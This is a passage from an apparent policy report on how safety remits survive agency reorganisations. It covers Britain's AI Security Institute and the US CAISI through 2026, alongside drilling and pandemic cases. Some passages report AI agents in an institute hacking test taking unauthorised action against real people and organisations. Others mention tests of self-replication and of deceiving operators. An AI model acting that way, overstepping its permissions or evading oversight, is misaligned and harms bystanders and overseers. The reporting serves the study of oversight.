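The usual account blames this combination, because an agency that brings in money from drilling has good reason not to obstruct it. The service had also plainly grown too friendly with the industry. The department's inspector general had reported that some employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people who worked for them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) describes how companies long exploited a weak regulator,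 though it also quotes the national commission on the spill, which called "failure of industry management" the root cause. After the spill, the government split the service into three.

Carrigan thinks this account runs together two different relationships, one between revenue and safety and the other between leasing and safety.

The service kept royalty collection separate from the regulation of drilling. Interior Secretary James Watt had created it in 1982 because the US Geological Survey, a science agency, had neglected royalty collection, and the separation was meant to prevent that from happening again. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) explains that the misconduct in the inspector general's reports was largely in the revenue unit, which was separate from the safety regulators in both location and function. According to Carrigan, the separation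 harmed revenue collection most, because the two sides could not coordinate their work.

He also argued that if revenue collection had been undermining safety, congressional oversight would probably have revealed it. This is less convincing because Congress watched the service mainly as a revenue collector and paid little critical attention to its safety work. It could easily have missed the problem.

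Leasing and safety were much closer together, since the people responsible for oversight worked closely with the people who leased federal property to oil companies. Carrigan accepts that this combination was riskier, but he traces any neglect of safety to political and public pressure for more drilling during the service's last fifteen years. Congress nearly abolished the service in the mid-1990s. The Deepwater Royalty Relief Act of 1995 then gave it a mission to increase leasing and a way to show legislators results. Members of Congress and President Obama generally praised the service until the spill, according to the Cato Institute review.

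He also partly blames the agency's structure. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he thinks the pressure worked largely because the service tied leasing and safety so tightly together. That structure let pressure from politicians reach the people overseeing safety. Separating those people from the leasing staff might have protected them, though a Congress determined to expand drilling could still have cut their budget or rewritten their instructions.

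The service is therefore mainly evidence that a safety team is vulnerable when it works beside the people whose output politicians want. It is a poor example of officials quietly abandoning a duty that politicians valued. An AI safety team that shares managers and deadlines with a product team is similarly vulnerable. The case gives much less reason to worry if the two teams merely belong to the same large organisation.

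Carrigan also describes a cycle in which governments combine agencies to improve coordination, break them up after a failure and combine them again once coordination suffers. Anyone judging a reorganisation soon after a disaster sees only the problem the disaster exposed.

### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, inside its business department. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, became chair in May and reported directly to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. The taskforce aimed to secure covid vaccines for Britain, help other countries get them and leave Britain better prepared for the next pandemic.

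Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so the taskforce bought several types at once. By early December 2020 it had contracts for five vaccines and up to 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, according to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. Britain gave its first dose outside a clinical trial on 8 December. Bingham stepped down at the end of that month.

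The work on preparedness went less well. In September 2021 the government cancelled an order with Valneva, a French company with a factory in Scotland. In April 2022 the owners of the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, a site near Oxford built largely with public money, sold it to the American manufacturer Catalent. The taskforce closed that October.

Bingham severely criticized what followed her departure. In a lecture at Oxford in November 2021, she complained that the civil service was averse to risk and had too few people who understood science, industry and manufacturing. A year later she told MPs that the government had let much of the taskforce's work on future pandemics lapse. She said she had first blamed inexperience but was starting to suspect that this was deliberate policy.

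The government held that the work had moved to permanent bodies. The UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over supply, was still buying covid vaccines. In December 2022 ministers completed a ten-year partnership with the American company Moderna, which agreed to build a research and manufacturing centre in Britain. This was a substantial investment in preparedness, though Bingham would have chosen a different one.

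Much of this disagreement arises because some of the taskforce's aims are easier to measure than others. Officials can count doses, and the purchase of doses survived. Most of Bingham's complaints concern preparedness, which is harder to measure. The multitask model predicts this pattern for a broad organisation.

However, the damage began before the taskforce was absorbed. The government cancelled the Valneva order a year before the taskforce closed, and the manufacturing centre was sold six months before the closure. Johnson, who had created the taskforce, was still prime minister both times. Fading urgency explains those losses better than the handoff does. The later transfer may have made things worse, but demand for covid vaccines was also falling by then, so the transfer's separate effect is very hard to see.

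The UK Covid-19 Inquiry provides better evidence that permanent departments with many duties can put off work on a distant danger to deal with a more immediate one. Its first report, in July 2024, found that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff and attention away from pandemic planning in the years before covid. The departments were following ministers' priorities, so officials alone were not to blame.

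### The White House pandemic directorate

President Obama's staff set up the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It was a small team within the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy. Its job was to watch for outbreaks and get health agencies, diplomats and the armed forces to prepare for them together. The directorate had a single subject and its own senior director, but it was not a task force because it had no end date.

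John Bolton became President Trump's national security adviser in April 2018. The next month the directorate's head, the retired admiral Tim Ziemer, left the council, and Bolton merged the team into a broader directorate for counterproliferation and biodefence. Some of the health staff moved across. The team was therefore absorbed soon after the national security adviser changed, even though the president was the same.

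Few people outside Washington cared until covid arrived. In March 2020 Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote in the *Washington Post* that Trump had closed the office and that its absence had contributed to a slow response. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that nobody had dissolved the office. He said that arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction and biodefence overlapped, that the council's staff had become too large and that the combined team was stronger. Bolton also denied that the change had done harm, and credited the team with helping handle an Ebola outbreak in Africa in 2018 and 2019.

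Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told a congressional committee that it "would be nice if the office was still there" but would not call its closure a mistake.

Cameron and Morrison disagree less about what happened than their articles suggest. Global health lost its own directorate and senior director, but some of the people and most of the duties remained. They disagree about whether that mattered. Morrison has the better case on the narrow question of warning the president. Bob Woodward reports in *Rage* (2020) that Bolton's successor, Robert O'Brien, told Trump on 28 January 2020 that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. Trump therefore received the warning, and how to respond was his decision.

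Cameron's case is stronger on the slow work that comes before a warning, such as running exercises and pressing agencies to fix the gaps the exercises expose. A senior director who handles only epidemics has more time for this than one who also handles nuclear weapons. Nobody can say how much more of this work the old directorate would have done. Morrison's argument that biological threats belong together is also reasonable.

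The later history looks more like Lewis's findings on political turnover. President Biden restored the directorate when he took office in January 2021 and brought Cameron back to run it. In December 2022 Congress created a White House pandemic office by law. By mid-2025, a few months into Trump's second term, American news organisations were reporting that this office had almost no staff. It still existed in law, but it was close to what Carpenter and Lewis call effectively dead.

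### Comparing the two on five measures

| Measure | Vaccine Taskforce | Pandemic directorate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of effort | Fell sharply: vaccines became one duty among many at the Health Security Agency | Fell: global health became one of several subjects in a merged team |
| Absolute resources | Spending fell as the emergency eased, so the effect of the handoff is unclear | Some staff moved and others left; former officials disagree about how much capacity remained |
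| Range of risks covered | Vaccine supply continued; how much work on future pandemics continued is in dispute | Formally unchanged |
| Authority | The power to buy vaccines passed to the new owner | Little to lose: the team could bring agencies together but not command them |
| Influence on decisions | Probably fell, since the chair's direct line to the prime minister went | Probably fell for routine preparation; warnings about covid still reached the president |

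Only the fall in share is certain in both cases, and any absorption would have caused it. The probable loss of influence is more serious. In each case, managers with more issues to handle replaced a person who worked on one danger and had access to senior leaders, a change one would expect from Ocasio's work on attention.

The Vaccine Taskforce is the more popular model for AI, and ministers cited it again when they set up the AI Taskforce of 2026. The comparison fits best at the start, when a government needs outside experts quickly and a prime minister is willing to clear obstacles for them. It fits less well later, because the Vaccine Taskforce had a product the public wanted, and people could see within months whether it had succeeded. AI safety researchers are trying to prevent events that may never happen, and the companies they test may prefer that they find nothing. An AI safety team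 could therefore copy the Vaccine Taskforce's methods and still have no comparable results to show a sceptical finance minister.

The pandemic directorate is a closer match for AISI and CAISI. It was a small expert staff working on a rare catastrophe, with no power to give orders and few visible successes in a quiet year. Such a team is easy to merge because its loss causes no obvious problems. But the directorate mainly coordinated other agencies, whereas AISI and CAISI test models themselves, which makes their output easier to follow after a move. Nobody kept a comparable record of the directorate's work, which is one reason its former officials could still argue in 2020 about whether it had closed.

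## The remit: Britain's AI taskforce and the institute that followed it

Britain has the longest record of one AI safety remit passing from one arrangement to the next. Between April 2023 and December 2026, the team responsible for it was first a task force, then a safety institute, then a security institute. It had two parent departments and served under three prime ministers: Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer from July 2024 and Andy Burnham from July 2026. Most of these changes came at different times, so it is often possible to tell which of them altered the remit.

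### One team with three tasks

When ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, safety was only one of its three tasks. It was to work on the safety of foundation models, find uses for them in the public sector and strengthen Britain's own capabilities. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses. The taskforce's initial £100 million had to cover all three tasks, and the announcement was mostly about helping the country build and adopt the technology.

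The emphasis changed over the summer, as Hogarth hired safety researchers and the leading AI companies pledged to give the team priority access to their models. The team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Markson, while Sunak was preparing to host the AI safety summit.

Safety therefore became a higher priority while the team was still temporary, mainly because a prime minister took an interest in it. The choice of baseline matters because almost any later version of the body looks devoted to safety compared with the taskforce of April 2023, while the taskforce of September 2023 sets a much higher standard.

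### What the institute inherited

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit, the government converted the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which kept the safety work and left the other two tasks to the technology department. Its mission, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test models, carry out basic research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The department expected the early tests to cover four areas:

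- Misuse: whether a model helps people to commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or obtain weapons.
- Harm to society: manipulation, damage to democracy, discrimination and biased answers.
- Safeguards: how easily a determined attacker can get round a model's protections.
- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

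This broad remit came with very little power. The institute would not be a regulator, certify models as safe or be responsible for decisions to release them. The companies had pledged to give the taskforce access, but those pledges did not carry over automatically, so the department could only promise to seek the same access for the institute.

The institute's funding was fairly secure by government standards. Ministers promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. A later government could easily decide that it didn't, so the budget was far from ring-fenced. The institute also got priority use of a £300 million network of public supercomputers, according to the UK government.

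This handoff does not support the common worry that safety mandates weaken when a permanent body takes over. Safety had been one of the taskforce's three tasks and became the institute's whole job. The institute covered a wide range of risks, and the technical team grew. The institute lacked authority, but so had the taskforce, so none was lost in the handoff.

However, converting a taskforce into a permanent body is an easy case for preserving a safety mandate. The institute kept the taskforce's chair, outside advisers and parent department, and shed the tasks that might have competed with safety. It did not become part of a broader organisation, so we learn little from it about what happens to mandates in that case.

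The split may also have made the institute's findings easier to ignore, because officials choosing uses for AI in public services now worked in a different team from the people who understood its dangers. The department did plan to send the findings to its new Central AI Risk Function, which tracked AI risks for the whole government.

### A new government keeps the institute

Starmer's Labour Party took power in July 2024, when no handoff was under way. The change of party is a useful test because Lewis found that such changes endanger American agencies. The British institute survived its first one and kept growing.

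In November 2024 the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that staff had evaluated 16 models. Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had worked with the institute to test their most advanced systems. The staff used three main methods. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model to measure its abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat then probed it in realistic scenarios. In "human uplift" studies, novices or students used AI to attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measured whether the AI improved their results.

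The new government also planned to give the institute a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards the power and independence its work would need. Two years later, companies were still giving the institute access only voluntarily. The first change of prime minister did the institute no immediate harm, but by the time Starmer left, ministers had not given it the greater authority they had promised.

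### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department would handle.

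Ministers presented this as hardly a change. According to the statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plans, which included tests for bias and discrimination, but it fits the institute's practice better. When Ilott and Leung described their tests three months before the renaming, they listed cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, but did not mention bias.

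Kyle seems to have made official a narrowing that had already largely happened. Making it official still mattered, because staff can return to a neglected part of their remit whenever they think it has become important, but after February 2025 testing models for bias would have meant going against the minister's stated wishes.

The reference to freedom of speech is odder, since the institute's founders had not made speech part of its work. The reason may be political. Kyle made his announcement at the Munich Security Conference on the same day that JD Vance, the American vice-president, accused European governments there of retreating from free speech. Britain needed American companies' goodwill to test their models, and perhaps the American government's too.

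Work on bias continued in Whitehall. The department pointed to its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for discrimination. But a scheme of that sort can't examine a company's model before release, as the institute could. The renaming therefore changed the range of risks covered, narrowing it in one place and widening it in another.

The different orders came from a minister in a newly elected government, so this was coalitional drift. A handoff did not cause either change, since the institute stayed in the same department and continued its main programme of testing.

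### Loss of control after the renaming

Kyle's letter kept the possibility that AI systems could escape human control in the remit, though a body devoted to security might be expected to study only criminals and hostile states. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

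The institute's publications are better evidence than a minister's letter. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining money and computing power. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of doing this but could already do many of the component tasks. The institute's research agenda, published the same year, included work on autonomous systems, alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it doesn't).

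According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, staff set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. They ran it 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

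The institute published its account a week later, even though the incident had happened in its own laboratory. The incident shows that the word "security" may cover more than it appears to, since an agent that attacks strangers during a hacking test is both a security problem and a failure of control.

Research on cyberattacks gives ministers findings they can use within weeks, but research on controlling future systems usually doesn't. The multitask model suggests that the second kind would gradually get less effort, even with both in the remit. The institute's publications up to December 2026 show little sign of this, but they don't show how staff divided their time, so a shift would be hard to see from outside.

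### The technology department disappears

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished the technology department as part of a plan he unveiled on his first day, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*. Sunak had created the department less than three and a half years earlier. The reorganisation was officially meant to build a stronger and more strategic centre of government, so it was about much more than AI.

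Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, describes how technology policy was divided. An enlarged business department took AI investment, infrastructure and growth, and the culture department took cyber security and digital government. AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also took responsibility for spreading AI through the civil service. In September, ministers admitted that a few policy areas had still not been assigned and that some staff did not know where they would work.

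The Institute for Government regretted the loss of the department, which it thought had a clear logic because it brought related policies together. By contrast, Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) argues that creating and scrapping a department wastes time, but that the standing and ability of the ministers matter more. The second point may well be right for AISI. It moved as a whole, with its testing programme intact, and its website still described it as part of the abolished department as late as 30 November. That suggests the move had not greatly disrupted daily work.

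There was at least one practical loss, because cyber security policy and the country's main testers of AI hacking skills are no longer in the same department.

### Close to power, beside a team promoting AI

Optimists about the move can point out that the new office combines the prime minister's own staff with the core of the Cabinet Office, which gives AISI's findings a shorter route to the prime minister. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, also gained rank. He had covered the institute in a more junior post under Starmer, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), and Burnham gave him a seat in cabinet. Burnham told MPs in September that this had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports.

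If Ocasio is right about attention, this should matter more than the size of the parent organisation. A danger that AISI finds could reach the cabinet within the week.

Pessimists can point to the AI Taskforce that Burnham set up in the same office, which directs the government's whole AI strategy and leads adoption across the public sector. In the Cabinet Office's announcement of 24 July, the prime minister, taskforce chair Patrick Vallance and Narayan all talked about growth and better public services. The announcement mentioned AISI in a single sentence, to record that responsibility for it would move. Vallance has a direct line to the prime minister, but the announcement did not give one to AISI's head.

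Narayan is responsible for both bodies and also serves in the business department that handles AI investment. His position resembles that of the official in the multitask model. Voters may notice shorter queues for public services before the next election, but they are unlikely to notice an accident that AISI prevented. When the two bodies compete for his time or the same funding, he will usually have more reason to favour the taskforce.

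This argument is partly right, but safety work was competing with the promotion of AI before the move. The 2023 taskforce had two promotional tasks. The technology department ran the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Starmer government's programme for growth through AI, and Kyle, in his letter on the renaming, justified AISI's work partly as a way to secure that growth. Burnham therefore moved the institute from one body that promoted AI to another. The move did, however, put the safety and promotion teams in the same office at the centre of government, where both depended on the prime minister's limited attention.

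Not all of the new neighbouring bodies promote AI. In October Narayan announced another task force, to protect government computers from attacks that use AI, after two pilots found more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

A body close to the prime minister may also become less attentive to Parliament. In September Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons business committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one. The request came in July, the month of the reorganisation, so the summer holidays or confusion over the move could explain the delay. One slow reply is weak evidence, but MPs are among the few outsiders who might notice if the remit began to shrink.

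### The people who moved between the two bodies

Existing personal connections often matter more than formal structure. In August 2026 Ollie Ilott, AISI's director in its first year, became head of the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This put someone who has spent time measuring AI's dangers in daily charge of the body that promotes it.

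Under Starmer, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister later.

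The case for integration is the hopeful reading of these appointments, that people trained in safety will bring that training to the team that decides how Britain uses AI. A gloomier reading is that AISI supplies the talent while the taskforce sets the work. Ilott's job is now to deliver adoption, and the multitask model gives no reason to expect his background to outweigh his present incentives for long.

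Leung's old position also makes the move look less dramatic. As one of AISI's most senior people, Leung was already advising the prime minister while the institute was still in the technology department, so it had a personal link to Downing Street before it had an official one. That link weakened two months after the relocation, for reasons unconnected with the reorganisation. AISI's place on the organisation chart would therefore show a gain in influence in July but not the possible loss in September.

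### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the pace of AI development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read two passages of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but they believed that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

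They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham responded with four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027:

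- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- Governments and developers should maximise the benefits of AI while keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

The Labour prime minister also credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute, which suggests that support for it crosses party lines.

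This is the best-documented case of AISI influencing a prime minister. It concerned loss of control, the part of the remit that the word "security" had seemed most likely to displace. The institute therefore seems very unlikely to have lost interest in the subject or access to the top of government.

The letter's effect is harder to judge. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He told the MPs that he had also been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there wanted governments to intervene. Byrne's committee had published many of the same principles two weeks earlier. The letter reached Burnham on a Sunday. The next afternoon his office published a finished announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), and released the letter about ten minutes later. His staff had probably prepared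 the policy already, and the letter gave it scientific authority and gave them an occasion to announce it.

AISI could also prompt government warnings before it moved. In April 2026, while it was still in the technology department, its tests showed that Anthropic's Mythos model was much better at hacking than any model it had previously examined. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that, in the same month, ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders about the danger. The move may partly explain why the November letter went to a more senior reader and dealt with a more speculative danger, but AI had also become considerably more capable in the seven months between the letters.

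### How Washington interrupted the tests

The institute's one clear setback in 2026 concerned its access to models, and it began outside Britain. AISI had been doing very well in the first half of the year. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had examined both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

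Four days before that statement, the American commerce secretary had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its latest models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Starmer was still prime minister then, and AISI was still in its old department.

In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, before release. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra about a week earlier. The White House then asked both companies to hold back new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the administration explained the request by saying these were American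 companies and American systems had to be secure first.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the tests would continue, as he had reportedly lobbied for them to. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

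The American restrictions started before the relocation, and the White House would presumably have had the same concerns about an institute in any British department, so the relocation should not be blamed for the interruption. It may even have helped to end it, because a cabinet minister with the prime minister's support has more influence in Washington than a junior one, though there is no way to check what a junior minister would have achieved.

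The episode exposes a weakness the institute has had since 2023. It could test a model only if the company agreed and, in practice, only if the American government did not object. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. A body that needs companies' consent to test their models has reason to be careful about offending them, even if no minister asks it to be. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough (UK Parliament). A British statute could have required companies to cooperate as a condition of selling in Britain, though it could not have overridden an American order.

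### Separating the handoffs from the prime ministers

| Stage | Budget | Technical staff | Range of risks | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce, April to November 2023 (Sunak) | Initial £100 million for three tasks | A small new team, built up from June | Safety of frontier AI, alongside adoption and national capability | Companies pledge priority access |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to February 2025 (Sunak, then Starmer) | The taskforce's 2024–25 funding, promised yearly to the end of the decade | More than 30 by May 2024 | Misuse, harm to society including bias, weak safeguards, loss of control | Voluntary; 16 models evaluated in the first year |
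| AI Security Institute in the technology department, February 2025 to July 2026 (Starmer) | About £66 million a year | More than 100 | Crime gets its own team; bias leaves; loss of control stays | Voluntary; early access to Mythos and Fable |
| AI Security Institute in the prime minister's office, from July 2026 (Burnham) | The announcement of the move gave no figure | The announcement gave no figure | No announced change; loss of control prominent in the November letter | Voluntary; Mythos 5.1 withheld in September, tests to continue from October |

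The figures of £66 million and more than 100 staff come from the institute's own website in 2025. The £66 million was for a single year of safety and security work, whereas the earlier £100 million was a start-up fund for three tasks, so the difference does not show a cut. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office still called AISI the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, but that is a comparison with other countries and would remain true after a fairly large cut.

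The prime minister stayed the same when the taskforce became an institute in 2023, and safety gained on every measure except authority, which did not change. The institute was still in place when Starmer became prime minister in 2024. Its resources and access continued to grow, but the new government later removed bias from its remit and failed to carry out the plan to put it on a statutory footing. If handoffs were the main danger, one would expect these setbacks to have followed the 2023 conversion instead.

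The relocation of 2026 is much harder to interpret, because Burnham arrived at the same time. It helps a little that Narayan was responsible for AISI both before and after, so not all of the political leadership changed. It also helps that the most visible loss, of access to Anthropic's model, has a cause in Washington that is independent of both Burnham's arrival and the move. The remaining measures showed no documented fall by early December.

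But four and a half months is a short time, and some of the predicted damage would happen slowly. A minister who favours adoption over safety is more likely to leave posts unfilled or refuse a request for computing power than to announce a smaller remit. Burnham, like Sunak in 2023, was also unusually interested in the dangers of AI that autumn, and the institute has yet to spend a long period in the prime minister's office under a prime minister without that interest.

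## Authority: the US AI Safety Institute after its executive order was revoked

The US AI Safety Institute, AISI's American counterpart, came under a much less sympathetic president in January 2025, when Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. The institute survived, kept testing models, and in 2026 signed agreements with more companies than before. But it lost some of its freedom to publish and had little part in the biggest American decisions about AI models that year.

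### What the order did and did not support

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It set deadlines for NIST to write guidance on testing AI models. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make companies tell the government when they were training very large models and share their safety test results.

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later and put it inside NIST, one of its agencies. The order does not mention the institute, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says the order established it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo created it to help with the department's new duties. Her successors could therefore rename or reorganise it without a new law.

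| Function | What it rested on | After the revocation of 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duty to report large training runs and test results | The order, through the Defense Production Act | Ended |
| NIST's deadlines for guidance on testing | The order | Lapsed, though NIST had already published much of the guidance |
| The institute itself | A decision by the commerce secretary | Stayed open |
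| Early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Voluntary agreements from August 2024 | Continued |
| Funding | Yearly appropriations by Congress | Continued |

Only the reporting duty compelled companies to do anything, and a different part of the Commerce Department, which handles export controls, administered it. The institute never had legal power over developers, so it lost none when the order was revoked. But it lost the support of a president who had made AI safety a priority, and companies had less reason to fear that refusing to cooperate would bring stricter rules.

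The institute may have had limited influence even before the order was revoked. With its British counterpart, it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024 and published the results. That was an achievement for a body about a year old, but there is no public case of its findings delaying a release. Its later loss of influence may therefore be smaller than it looks.

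### What changed with the name

When it was founded, the institute was supposed to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study both new risks and known harms. Its range of work was similar to the British institute's in 2023.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint did not fit the institute, whose standards were voluntary and had not limited anyone.

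The new list of duties kept the testing of models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. According to NIST, the center would also:

- assess the abilities of American and foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for hidden weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in systems from rival countries;
- represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments;
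- help to secure American dominance of international standards.

The list left out content authentication and most harms to society, so it covered a narrower range of risks. Britain had made a similar change four months earlier, when it removed bias from AISI's remit. The American change went further because it added work that has little to do with safety. Lobbying against foreign rules is closer to trade policy, and it leaves staff less time for testing.

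Even so, some supporters of more AI oversight were pleased. MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the focus on evaluating models and their weaknesses. Carson added that lawmakers now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority, which it lacked.

The center continued to work much as before. According to NIST, it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published advice on the statistics of testing language models, and agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI products. That agreement gave it a possible source of influence that the original institute had lacked, since companies care about what the government will buy.

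### April and May 2026: a lost director and more access

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since at least February, when the Pentagon called the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to waive its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*.

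Burns's removal was a bad sign for the center's independence, but it is weaker evidence of hostility to testing. Within weeks, Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, announced the largest expansion of the center's access to models.

In May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Trump's AI plan and Lutnick's instructions. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI staff could test the models in classified settings and study versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Removing safeguards lets testers learn how dangerous a model would be if someone got round them, not just how well the finished product refuses dangerous requests.

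The center now had agreements with five leading developers, up from two under Biden, and the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called it "the right institutional home" for this work. But the agreements remained voluntary. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new ones from its website without explanation.

The US center's budget rose by half in two years, and only because of a loan, while the number of companies with agreements more than doubled. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives the first budget, in March 2024, as $10 million. In 2026 the center had about $15 million, made up of another $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AISI has more than three times the staff and almost six times the money, according to Transformer. The figures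 in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put Britain's annual budget at about eight times the American one.

### The order of 2 June

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and it restricted access to trusted partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank executives. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models the way the government approves medicines.

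An executive order was due on 21 May, but Trump pulled it at the last minute after technology executives objected and his own advisers raised concerns. The draft would have given the government access to the most powerful models for up to 90 days before developers shared them with other trusted partners. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CSIS thinks the shorter period was probably a compromise between administration officials worried about security and others who shared the industry's fear that regulation would harm innovation.

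The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three parts of the government lead the work on frontier models: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had 60 days to do two things:

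1. Create a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government early access if it is.

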